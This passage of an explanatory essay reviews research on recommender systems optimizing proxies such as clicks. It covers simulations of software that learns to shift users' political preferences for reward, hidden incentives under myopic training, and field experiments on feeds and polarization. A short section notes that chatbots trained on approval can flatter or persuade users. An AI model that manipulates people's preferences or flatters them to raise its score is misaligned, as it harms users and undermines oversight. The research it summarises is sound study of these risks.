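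### How far do the assumptions hold?

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts that omitted attributes fall to their floors but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for calling this harmful, partly because it is too weak. The theorem shows that optimization would be terrible if the floors were low, but they may not be. If the platform in the example were badly run and used only four of its ten units, two on each quality, its value would be 2.83. Putting all ten units into attractiveness, at (10, 0), would raise the value to 3.16 and leave users better off, even with informativeness at zero.

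Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it rules out every utility function that has a lowest possible value. Neth converts an ordinary utility into one that stays between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order. This new utility violates compactness, yet optimizing the proxy still leads to the same bad state. So a proxy can fail even when the possible harm is limited.

Neth proposes two simpler conditions. Minimal Balance holds if the best feasible state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Optimizing the proxy then can't reach the best state. Actual Balance, which is stricter, holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. In the example, a platform starting at (2, 8)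 meets both conditions, since the best it can do without informativeness is 3.16, below its current 4.24. The badly run platform meets only Minimal Balance.

This is a better guide to real feeds because it replaces an abstract property with a question people can argue about, which is whether users would be worse off than they are now if the feed were as uninformative, or as repetitive, as possible. A user who gets most of their news from the feed probably would be, while one who only wants to watch cat videos probably wouldn't.

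Other assumptions are harder to defend. The basic model assumes that the proxy is one part of what people value. But hardly anyone values clicking for its own sake, and platforms count clicks because they tend to go with satisfaction. Neth shows that the theorem about floors extends to such correlated proxies. However, all these results describe the long run without specifying how long that is. They also assume a fixed proxy, while X changed one weight four times in about four months. The model also leaves out strategic behavior, such as writing posts to exploit the weights.

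### What the proposed remedies need

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several remedies would work within their model. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any increase in the proxy also increases the value. If the badly run platform had to keep informativeness at 2, it could put its unused effort into raising attractiveness to 8, and the value would rise from 2.83 to 4.24. A platform already using all ten units could gain nothing this way.

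Another remedy is to keep updating the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value that a little more of it would add, relative to the resources it would use. At (2, 8) attractiveness is twice as sensitive as informativeness, and at (5, 5) they are equal. If the proxy always covers the most sensitive attributes, small improvements in it also give people more of what they want, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources. If it may waste them, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. People also have to replace the proxy before the robot moves too far, so the robot must change the world slowly enough for them to react and must not interfere with their ability to change its target.

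Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If the proxy always includes the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps the other attributes unchanged, the world converges to the best state that resources allow.

Neth objects that this assumes away the original problem. To know the sensitivities, people would have to measure each attribute and its effect on total value, but they use proxies because they can't. Freezing attributes that nobody can measure is no easier. Neth instead suggests optimizing the best available proxy, stopping when things start getting worse, and looking for a better one. People would need only a general sense of whether things are getting better or worse. This approach isn't guaranteed to reach the best state, and things may get worse from the start. Neth also notes that legal or institutional pressures may keep people optimizing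 after they have noticed the problem.

X's edits are a crude form of updating the proxy. Its staff saw people writing posts just to get replies and prepared to stop counting those replies, which they could do because such posts are fairly easy to recognize. It would be much harder to notice that users were slowly becoming less well informed, and the platform's main evidence about its users is their behavior, which may be misleading.

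### When a longer visit is a worse one

Kleinberg and colleagues explain why with a model of a platform that sincerely wants to benefit its users. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

Each user in the model has two ways of deciding. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 thinks ahead, and its preferences are assumed to be what the user really wants. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the item triggers system 1, and the user goes on to the next item whatever system 2 would prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". While system 2 is interested, an item is worth v on average. For every item, the user gives up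 W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

A visit therefore has two phases. During the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. In the second the user has had enough but keeps scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items, losing W on each. Adding these up gives:

- expected length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

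If the benefit would be negative, system 2 decides not to visit. The term with p lengthens the visit and reduces the benefit. The table shows the effect when v = 2 and W = 1.

| Version of the feed | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

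In an A/B test that measured session length, the two middle versions would score equally well, and both would score far better than the original. For users, however, one is nearly twice as good as the original and the other is almost worthless. No amount of data on session length would distinguish them. A well-meaning outsider who built a browser plug-in to re-rank posts by the user's past activity would have the same problem.

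Engagement gained by making the feed harder to stop using, without making it more worthwhile, therefore reduces the user's benefit. But the two often go together, since a funnier video may be both more enjoyable and harder to turn off. Suppose that v rises from 2 by the same amount as p. The benefit then grows from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, and engagement grows with it. Beyond that point the benefit falls while visits continue to get longer, until at a p of about 0.9 they average more than 14 items and are worth nothing to the user. Engagement is therefore not always bad. It can be a good guide for years and then stop being one, with no change in the data to show when that happened.

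Users in this model quit when visits aren't worth it. A company that keeps raising p sees its numbers improve until people suddenly leave, and the longest visits come just before they do. Quitting limits the harm, since nobody ends up worse off on average than if the platform didn't exist. This assumes that users can judge whether a visit will be worthwhile and are free to stay away. The protection is weaker for someone whose friends, customers or local news are all on one platform.

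Companies could get better evidence of what users want by asking them. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even small amounts of other data can help a platform learn which kind of content it has. X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey, and a tap on "not interested" is probably more considered than another few seconds of scrolling. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume that what users want stays the same however long they use the feed, so their model leaves out preference shift, a change in what a user wants caused by what the system shows.

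## Can a recommender system learn to change its users without planning to?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that recommender systems learn to change users' preferences because doing so increases clicks. In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, quoted in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing …*, he writes that the way to maximize clicks is to make users more predictable by changing their preferences, rather than to show them what they already like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

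He is more cautious in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), where he says that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". He adds that nobody really knows, because social media companies don't share their records of what users see and click.

The forum poster accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do this, but doubted that any did yet. Changing people is hard, so the clicks gained that way might be indistinguishable from random noise. They might also be few compared with the clicks gained by showing people what they already like.

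The answer depends largely on how companies train the system. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell says that algorithms learn to manipulate people in pursuit of a long-term objective. Many recommender systems have no long-term objective and instead use myopic optimization, which means they choose each item for its immediate score and ignore its effect on later scores.

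### A three-step example

Suppose a feed shows one post at a time, on either topic A or topic B. Users click posts on A with probability 0.6. They click a post on B with probability 0.3 the first time they see one, and with probability 0.9 after that.

| Steps counted | Expected clicks if the feed always shows A | Expected clicks if it always shows B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
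| 3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

A myopic system compares 0.6 with 0.3 and shows A. Long-horizon optimization chooses actions for their total score over many future steps, so a system that counts three or more steps shows B.

Designers usually train long-horizon systems with reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. They pick a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a click t steps from now counts as γ^t of a click now. With γ = 0, the system is completely myopic. If the user stays indefinitely, always showing A is worth 0.6/(1 − γ) and always showing B is worth 0.3 + 0.9γ/(1 − γ), so B is worth more whenever γ is above 0.5.

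A company can get the same result without reinforcement learning. Suppose its engineers write two rules, "always show A" and "always show B", and try each on a random half of users. Neither rule predicts anything or plans ahead. But if the A/B test counts clicks over three steps, the company will keep the rule that shows B, whereas it would have kept A if the test had stopped after one step. The length of the test matters in much the same way as γ does in reinforcement learning.

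Changing what the software predicts can also have this effect. A model that predicts clicks on the current post scores A higher. If engineers instead trained it to predict a user's clicks over three steps, using records of people who kept seeing the same topic, it would score A at 1.8 and B at 2.1. Software that simply picks the highest score would then show B.

Even a myopic system can change users by accident. Recommender systems sometimes show an item at random to gather data. If that item is on topic B, the user's chance of clicking B rises to 0.9, and a myopic system that detects the rise will show B from then on. The user changes as much as under the long-horizon system, although the myopic system did not choose B for its effect on later clicks. Such accidents are likely only when the change is easy to cause. If users had to see B five times before they liked it, random showings would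 rarely be enough, but a long-horizon system or a long enough test could still favor B.

The numbers don't tell us whether the change is harmful. B could be jazz or a conspiracy theory.

### How selection can bring back a hidden incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that keeping software myopic, the obvious remedy if long-horizon training is the problem, is harder than it sounds. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present when some behavior would raise a system's score, and hidden when the system would not learn that behavior however long it trained. In the three-step example, the incentive to show B is present from the start, but myopic training hides it.

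Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its previous choice. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. They set γ to 0, which means only the current round's reward counts, so the learner should defect. With ordinary training, it nearly always did.

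They then used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Each learner's own training still counted only the immediate reward, but learners that happened to cooperate benefited from their earlier cooperation, so they scored well and the procedure copied them.

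Q-learning, a common method that estimates how much reward each action brings, failed even without any copying. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time with γ still at 0. It usually repeated its last choice, so most of its data on each action came from rounds that followed the same action. This made cooperation look about as good as defection. Giving a system a myopic objective therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave myopically.

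Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, which they scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Its simulated users become more interested in any topic that the recommender puts at the top of the page, and they visit less often if the top article doesn't interest them. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by changing users' interests or by driving away users who are hard to predict. With 20 learners and copying every ten steps, accuracy rose sooner than without copying, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. At equal accuracy, copying led to more change among learners that were right more than 60% of the time, but less among weaker ones.

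The experiment shows that selecting among myopic learners can increase the shift in simulated users' preferences. It doesn't show that news feeds change people, because the simulation was designed to include preference shift. Population-based training resembles a company's cycle of A/B tests in that both repeatedly keep whatever scored best. However, a company usually compares only a few versions at a time, and people propose many of the changes.

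Krueger and colleagues tried to fix the problem by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner would not benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple games but not in the news simulation. The three-step example suggests one way it can fail. If the two rules swapped users after every step, the rule that shows B would catch up in clicks at the fourth step and lead from the fifth. By then all users would have seen B, and only the rule that shows B could get the extra clicks.

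### What long-horizon training does to simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a political news feed. The software makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and its reward depends on clicks. A "strong left" user initially clicks left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and other posts with probability 0.1. Seeing posts from the other side makes users more likely to click posts from their own, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization, but they say the rule is greatly simplified.

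They trained the software by Q-learning on five kinds of users, this time counting future rewards. For left-wing users, it learned a strategy with three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts and used the clicks to work out the user's politics.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, even though these users seldom clicked them.
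3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the users now clicked more often than before.

The software did the reverse with right-wing users, showing them left-wing posts first and right-wing posts afterwards. For a strong left user, showing seven right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones loses about two clicks. If the user's click probability then reaches the maximum, the next 15 left-wing posts bring in about five extra clicks. The software used the same strategy on kinds of users that were not in its training. It did not use it on centrists, because nothing it showed them could make them click more.

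Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a cruder recommender that picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had earned the most clicks per post. It earned a similar total reward, so a company in this simulated world would lose little by avoiding the polarizing strategy. But when Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training several times, it produced the polarizing strategy each time, so the company could not rely on training to find the safer option.

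They define software as exploiting the opportunity to tamper if it makes some recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. The definition doesn't mention intentions. They wrote it for reinforcement learning, but it can also describe the A/B test in the three-step example, because the test would have kept A if B's click probability had stayed at 0.3.

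In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) compared myopic and long-horizon recommenders. They represented preferences as directions on a circle and gave all users roughly the same starting preferences. In their model, users choose less randomly when their preferences are in certain parts of the circle, so the recommender gets more engagement from users who move there. Users also gradually adjust their preferences to what they expect the recommender to offer. The long-horizon recommender moved users away from their starting preferences and gathered them in one region. The myopic recommender had a similar but much weaker effect.

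The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences: the ones they had when they chose, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
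| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender scores best when judged by the users it has changed and worst when judged by their original preferences. A company that measures only engagement sees only the first column. The penalty greatly improves the other two columns but reduces engagement somewhat, which gives a company a reason not to use it.

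To apply such a penalty, a company would have to forecast how a new recommender would change its users. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this from the kind of data a platform already has on what it showed people and what they chose. The model correctly ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, but it overestimated the unpenalized one's combined score for the three columns, predicting 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33.

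All of these results come from simulations with invented users. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they noted that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind happens in practice. The simulations show that ordinary training methods can find a strategy of changing users when one exists and increases the system's reward, but not how easily real people change or in which direction.

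Researchers also disagree about which changes to penalize. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to using a random feed as the standard for natural change, because users welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. They give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. They propose that recommenders learn people's meta-preferences, meaning preferences about their own preferences, but admit that a system might then change those too. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell also says that a ban on all preference change would make no sense, since even reading the *Financial Times* changes what a person wants.

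### How far ahead do deployed systems look?

In 2019, the year *Human Compatible* came out, *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* described YouTube's policy for ranking videos as myopic because it scored them by predicted immediate engagement. The researchers replaced this score with an estimate of long-term engagement, but only in a live experiment. If Russell's explanation requires the ranking software itself to pursue a long-term objective, it doesn't fit YouTube's standard ranking policy at that time. It could still fit the company's process of testing and choosing versions of the software.

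A reply to the forum post pointed out that Facebook had already experimented with using reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. Since then, recommender systems that optimize over longer horizons have moved from experiments into regular use. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google deployed on YouTube. It uses predictions of users' short-term behavior to choose a list of videos intended to maximize long-term satisfaction.

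*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports trials by the Chinese video company Kuaishou of a reinforcement learning system designed to raise the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. The company tested it on 20% of the users of a live-streaming feed, more than 20 million people, and revenue rose by 38.64%. In a second trial on its short-video feed, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

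*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Pinterest, reports that reinforcement learning remains scarce in the largest recommender systems, because there are hundreds of millions of items to explore and rebuilding existing software is costly and risky. To get around these obstacles, the researchers used the existing myopic model to simulate users, then trained a long-horizon system on the simulation. In a live A/B test on a video platform, the new system raised the number of videos people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%.

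The software's training horizon was one simulated session, which ended when the user left. During a session, the user's profile stayed the same, and only the record of recent items and reactions changed. The software could therefore learn to take advantage of a passing mood, but it could not learn from this training that it could change someone's interests over several months.

Other systems account for users' later behavior without reinforcement learning. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest system that predicts whether a user will save an item and later return to it, then places items with high predictions near the top. This is similar to scoring topics A and B by their clicks over three steps. The ranking software maximizes a number that depends on what the user does later, even though the software doesn't plan.

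These systems weaken the part of the forum poster's objection that concerns noise, because a platform that can detect a 0.021% rise in retention can also detect a very small gain from changing its users. The other part still stands, since showing people what they already like may produce much larger gains.

Higher retention also doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. Ben Ayed and colleagues say that myopic systems can give people repetitive and narrow recommendations, and a longer horizon might simply fix that. It might also discourage wasting users' time. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people stop visiting a feed that does this, and a company that looks only at today's session won't anticipate their leaving. A longer horizon therefore increases the reward for not annoying users as well as the reward for changing them, and the published figures combine both effects.

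### When does a feed steer?

In a reply to Ngo, Christiano wrote that Facebook's news feed would be steering toward polarization if it chose posts because of their long-term polarizing effect. He thought the polarization was only a side effect, so he compared the feed to a toaster.

This describes a myopic feed that finds topic B by chance well, but it poorly describes a feed that shows B because that increases later clicks. The second feed depends on the change in the user, and better software would produce that change more effectively. Even then, the feed would steer people toward whatever makes them click more, which may or may not be polarization.

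Christiano considered A/B testing much closer to steering, because it would steer the future if companies extended it to longer periods and to effects across many users, instead of assigning each user to a group independently. Ordinary tests can miss both slow effects and effects that spread between users. If people take a month to develop a taste for version B and the test lasts two weeks, the company will probably keep version A. If users who see B get their friends interested in it, some of those friends will be in the group that sees A, so both groups change and comparing them misses part of the effect. A test that assigned whole towns to one version or the other would capture more of it.

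He also agreed with Ngo that such systems could steer the very long-term future only if what they learned over short periods carried over to much longer ones. A two-week test can't select systems for their effect on society in ten years. After hundreds of these tests, a company's users may still have very different tastes from when it started, but none of the tests will have compared that outcome with an alternative.

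### Chatbots trained on approval

Developers also train chatbots on people's approval, such as ratings of the chatbots' answers. Approval is a proxy, and it creates an incentive similar to that of clicks. Krueger and colleagues point out that any system trained on human feedback could improve its score by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. A chatbot might get better ratings by giving better answers, by flattering the user, or by persuading the user that a poor answer is good.

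But a chatbot is a general system. A recommender can only choose among posts that already exist, while a chatbot can write a new argument for a particular person and respond to their objections. If a chatbot learns to manipulate people for approval, that is evidence that approval is a risky proxy, but much weaker evidence about whether a system that only ranks videos could do the same.

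## What have recommender systems been shown to do to users and politics?

Measuring how easily people change requires experiments on real feeds, because the designers of a simulation decide how easily its users change. These field experiments work like A/B tests, except that researchers run them with consenting users and compare the groups' survey answers as well as their behavior. If the groups differ by more than chance can explain, the difference in their feeds is the likely cause.

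Many of these experiments compare a platform's usual ranking with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. Others keep the usual ranking but move certain posts up or down. Researchers often report the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.1 SD moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

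Several of the largest experiments come from one project, in which Meta and outside academics studied Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Meta could not block any results but helped shape the research questions and methods. Michael Wagner, a professor who monitored the project, judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the team's independence.

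### Time spent

Engagement-based ranking keeps people on a platform longer. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months, and those users spent substantially less time on both platforms. The study had around 40,000 volunteers, according to a news report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). According to Iyer, the users with chronological feeds also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of the time Meta gains through ranking would otherwise go to other companies' recommender systems.

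Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a similar experiment without the platform's help in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026). They paid 4,965 active US users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 SD. Switching the other way lowered the index by 0.06 SD, which could be due to chance.

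A platform can change its ranking substantially without people spending much less time on it. In another of the 2020 experiments, researchers removed all reshared posts from some volunteers' Facebook feeds. According to Iyer's figures, this reduced their daily time on Facebook by only about 5%.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings with a browser extension that rearranged posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election, with 9,386 participants. Two of the rankings moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. A third added news from reliable outlets. The other two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans, and the other with posts that contradicted stereotypes about the two groups.

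On average, the new rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. So X's own ranking was probably not maximizing the time these users spent there. In this respect, X resembles the badly run platform in the earlier square-root example.

### What people see

Most Facebook feeds contain little politics, and only a minority are extremely one-sided. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) analyzed what active adult US users saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed,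 and news made up 6.7%.

These figures combine the effect of the ranking with the effect of people's own choice of friends and pages. The chronological feed helps to separate the two. Facebook users whom Guess and colleagues moved to that feed saw fewer posts from like-minded sources (48.1% instead of 53.7%) and slightly fewer from opposing ones (18.7% instead of 20.7%). They also saw almost 50% less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources, so Facebook's ranking had increased incivility and filtered out some unreliable material.

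Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and this result led to a dispute. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. The algorithmic feed in the comparison was therefore not Facebook's usual one. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that began on election day and covered more than half of the experiment.

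If both percentages measured the same thing, Facebook's usual ranking would still have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. The emergency changes would then explain a little under half of the reported difference. These estimates are rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the exact dates of most of Meta's changes are not public.

Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* quotes a press report in which an editor at *Science*, which published the experiment, said the paper didn't warrant a correction but he was concerned about people citing it. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions. Whatever the exact size of the effect, Meta could apparently reduce the spread of unreliable news when it chose to. According to Bagchi and colleagues, some employees say the company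 later dropped the measures for the sake of growth.

X is much more political, and its ranking changes the mix of posts more visibly. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would have seen in each type of feed.

| Posts on X | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
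| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Average number of likes | 2,781 | 13,212 |

The largest change is that posts from news organizations fall by more than half. The difference in likes is partly circular, because a post that the algorithm shows to more people has more chances to get likes.

A feed might contain more anger because users want it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant rated the ten tweets at the top of their algorithmic feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed, with the two sets mixed in random order.

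Political tweets from the algorithmic feed expressed much more anger than those from the chronological feed (0.75 SD), and tweets from the algorithmic feed were more hostile to the other political side (0.24 SD). Reading them made participants feel worse about the other side (−0.17 SD). When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like these, participants slightly preferred the algorithmic feed's tweets overall (0.06 SD) but liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's (−0.18 SD).

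This is direct evidence for the problem Kleinberg and colleagues modeled, in which people respond to content they would rather not have. It also suggests the problem is limited, since engagement was a passable proxy for what these users wanted in most of the feed and failed mainly on politics.

One possible reason is that people reply to posts they dislike. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* reports that X's feed amplifies content that conflicts with many users' own values, especially those of Democrats. It proposes that Democrats argue with such posts, and that the algorithm learns from their replies to show them more of these posts. This is plausible because X's algorithm weights replies heavily, but nobody has yet tested the explanation experimentally.

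Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets that each participant said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the participant's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they want can therefore make a feed less angry but more one-sided. The test was narrow because the feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per person.

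There is limited evidence for the stronger accusation that YouTube's recommendations lead people down "rabbit holes" to ever more extreme videos. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many went looking for them. Gauthier and colleagues say earlier research on YouTube found little evidence of filter bubbles, meaning feeds that show people only what they already agree with.

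Some researchers study recommender systems with bots, automated accounts that watch videos and record the recommendations that follow. These experiments can show what YouTube recommends to somebody with a particular viewing history, but not how many people have that history, whether they would watch the recommended videos, or whether the videos would change their minds.

### Political attitudes

The Meta experiments changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. After three months, people with chronological feeds were about as polarized, and knew about as much about politics, as people with Facebook's or Instagram's usual ranking. Removing reshared posts had no detectable effect on polarization either.

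In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues tried to weaken echo chambers by reducing the share of like-minded content in some users' feeds from 53.7% to 36.2% for three months. None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. The measures included affective polarization, the difference between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one.

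The change affected a large share of the feed but may have removed few like-minded political posts. Participants in the altered group saw about 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. If political posts were as rare in their feeds as in the median feed, only three or four of the 51 missing posts would have been political. Nyhan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, adding that people get political information from many other places and that persuasion is difficult during a heated election.

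On X, the feed did change political opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on for people who had used the chronological feed moved an index of their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. With the algorithmic feed, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% without it. Similarly, 40.9% viewed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively, compared with 33.4%. The effect came mostly from Republicans and independents. Affective polarization and stated party allegiance did not change.

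Switching the algorithm off had no such effect on people who were already using it. A small sample does not explain this, since more participants started with the algorithmic feed (3,759) than with the chronological one (1,206).

It is unclear whether the conservative shift is a side effect of optimizing a proxy (engagement) or reflects the wishes of X's owner, Elon Musk. An earlier study, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, found that Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, before Musk bought the platform. That makes a side effect more plausible but doesn't rule out a deliberate tilt in 2023. The distinction matters for the loss-of-control scenario because an owner who tilts a feed on purpose still controls it.

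Other experiments targeted hostile political posts directly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed attitudes such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Their browser extension moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, including three days with no changes to feeds.

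Participants rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The first effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 4 degrees, but roughly equal effects in opposite directions make chance a less likely explanation.

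Stray and colleagues found a similar effect over a much longer period. Across their five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, as much as it has typically widened in two and a half years in the United States. The most effective rankings were the one that added reliable news and the one that moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down. General trust in others rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but support for partisan violence did not detectably change.

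With ten main outcomes, there was a fair chance that at least one would be statistically significant by luck. However, the estimates for all five rankings pointed toward less polarization, and the result is close to that of Piccardi and colleagues. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so the same changes might have had a larger effect if the platforms had made them.

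*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024), led by Matthew Gentzkow and Hunt Allcott of Stanford University, tested the more drastic step of leaving a platform altogether. Some of the 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the study deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the vote. They took part less in politics, mainly because they did less online, but they did not become less polarized (SIEPR, *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*). People who left Facebook were also somewhat less likely to report voting for Trump, but that result did not meet the strict standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

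An earlier experiment in 2018 did find that leaving Facebook reduced polarization. But ranking may not be the cause of such effects, since people who deactivate also lose their groups, their friends' posts and the ability to post.

| Experiment | Change | Participants and length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | About 40,000; 3 months | None detected |
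| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content on Facebook | 23,377; 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on, X | 1,206; 7 weeks | Views 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off, X | 3,759; 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile political posts, X | 727; 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
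| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile political posts, X | 529; 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit | 9,386; 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* | Accounts deactivated | 35,442; 6 weeks | No detected change in polarization |

### Why the results differ

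The results differ partly because the experiments varied in how precisely they targeted hostile politics. Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photos, which reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed. In the feeds Piccardi and colleagues studied, hostile political posts made up about a tenth of what people saw, and the extension removed around nine-tenths of them from view. They had also recruited only people whose feeds contained a certain amount of politics. An effect detectable under these conditions could be undetectable in an average Facebook feed.

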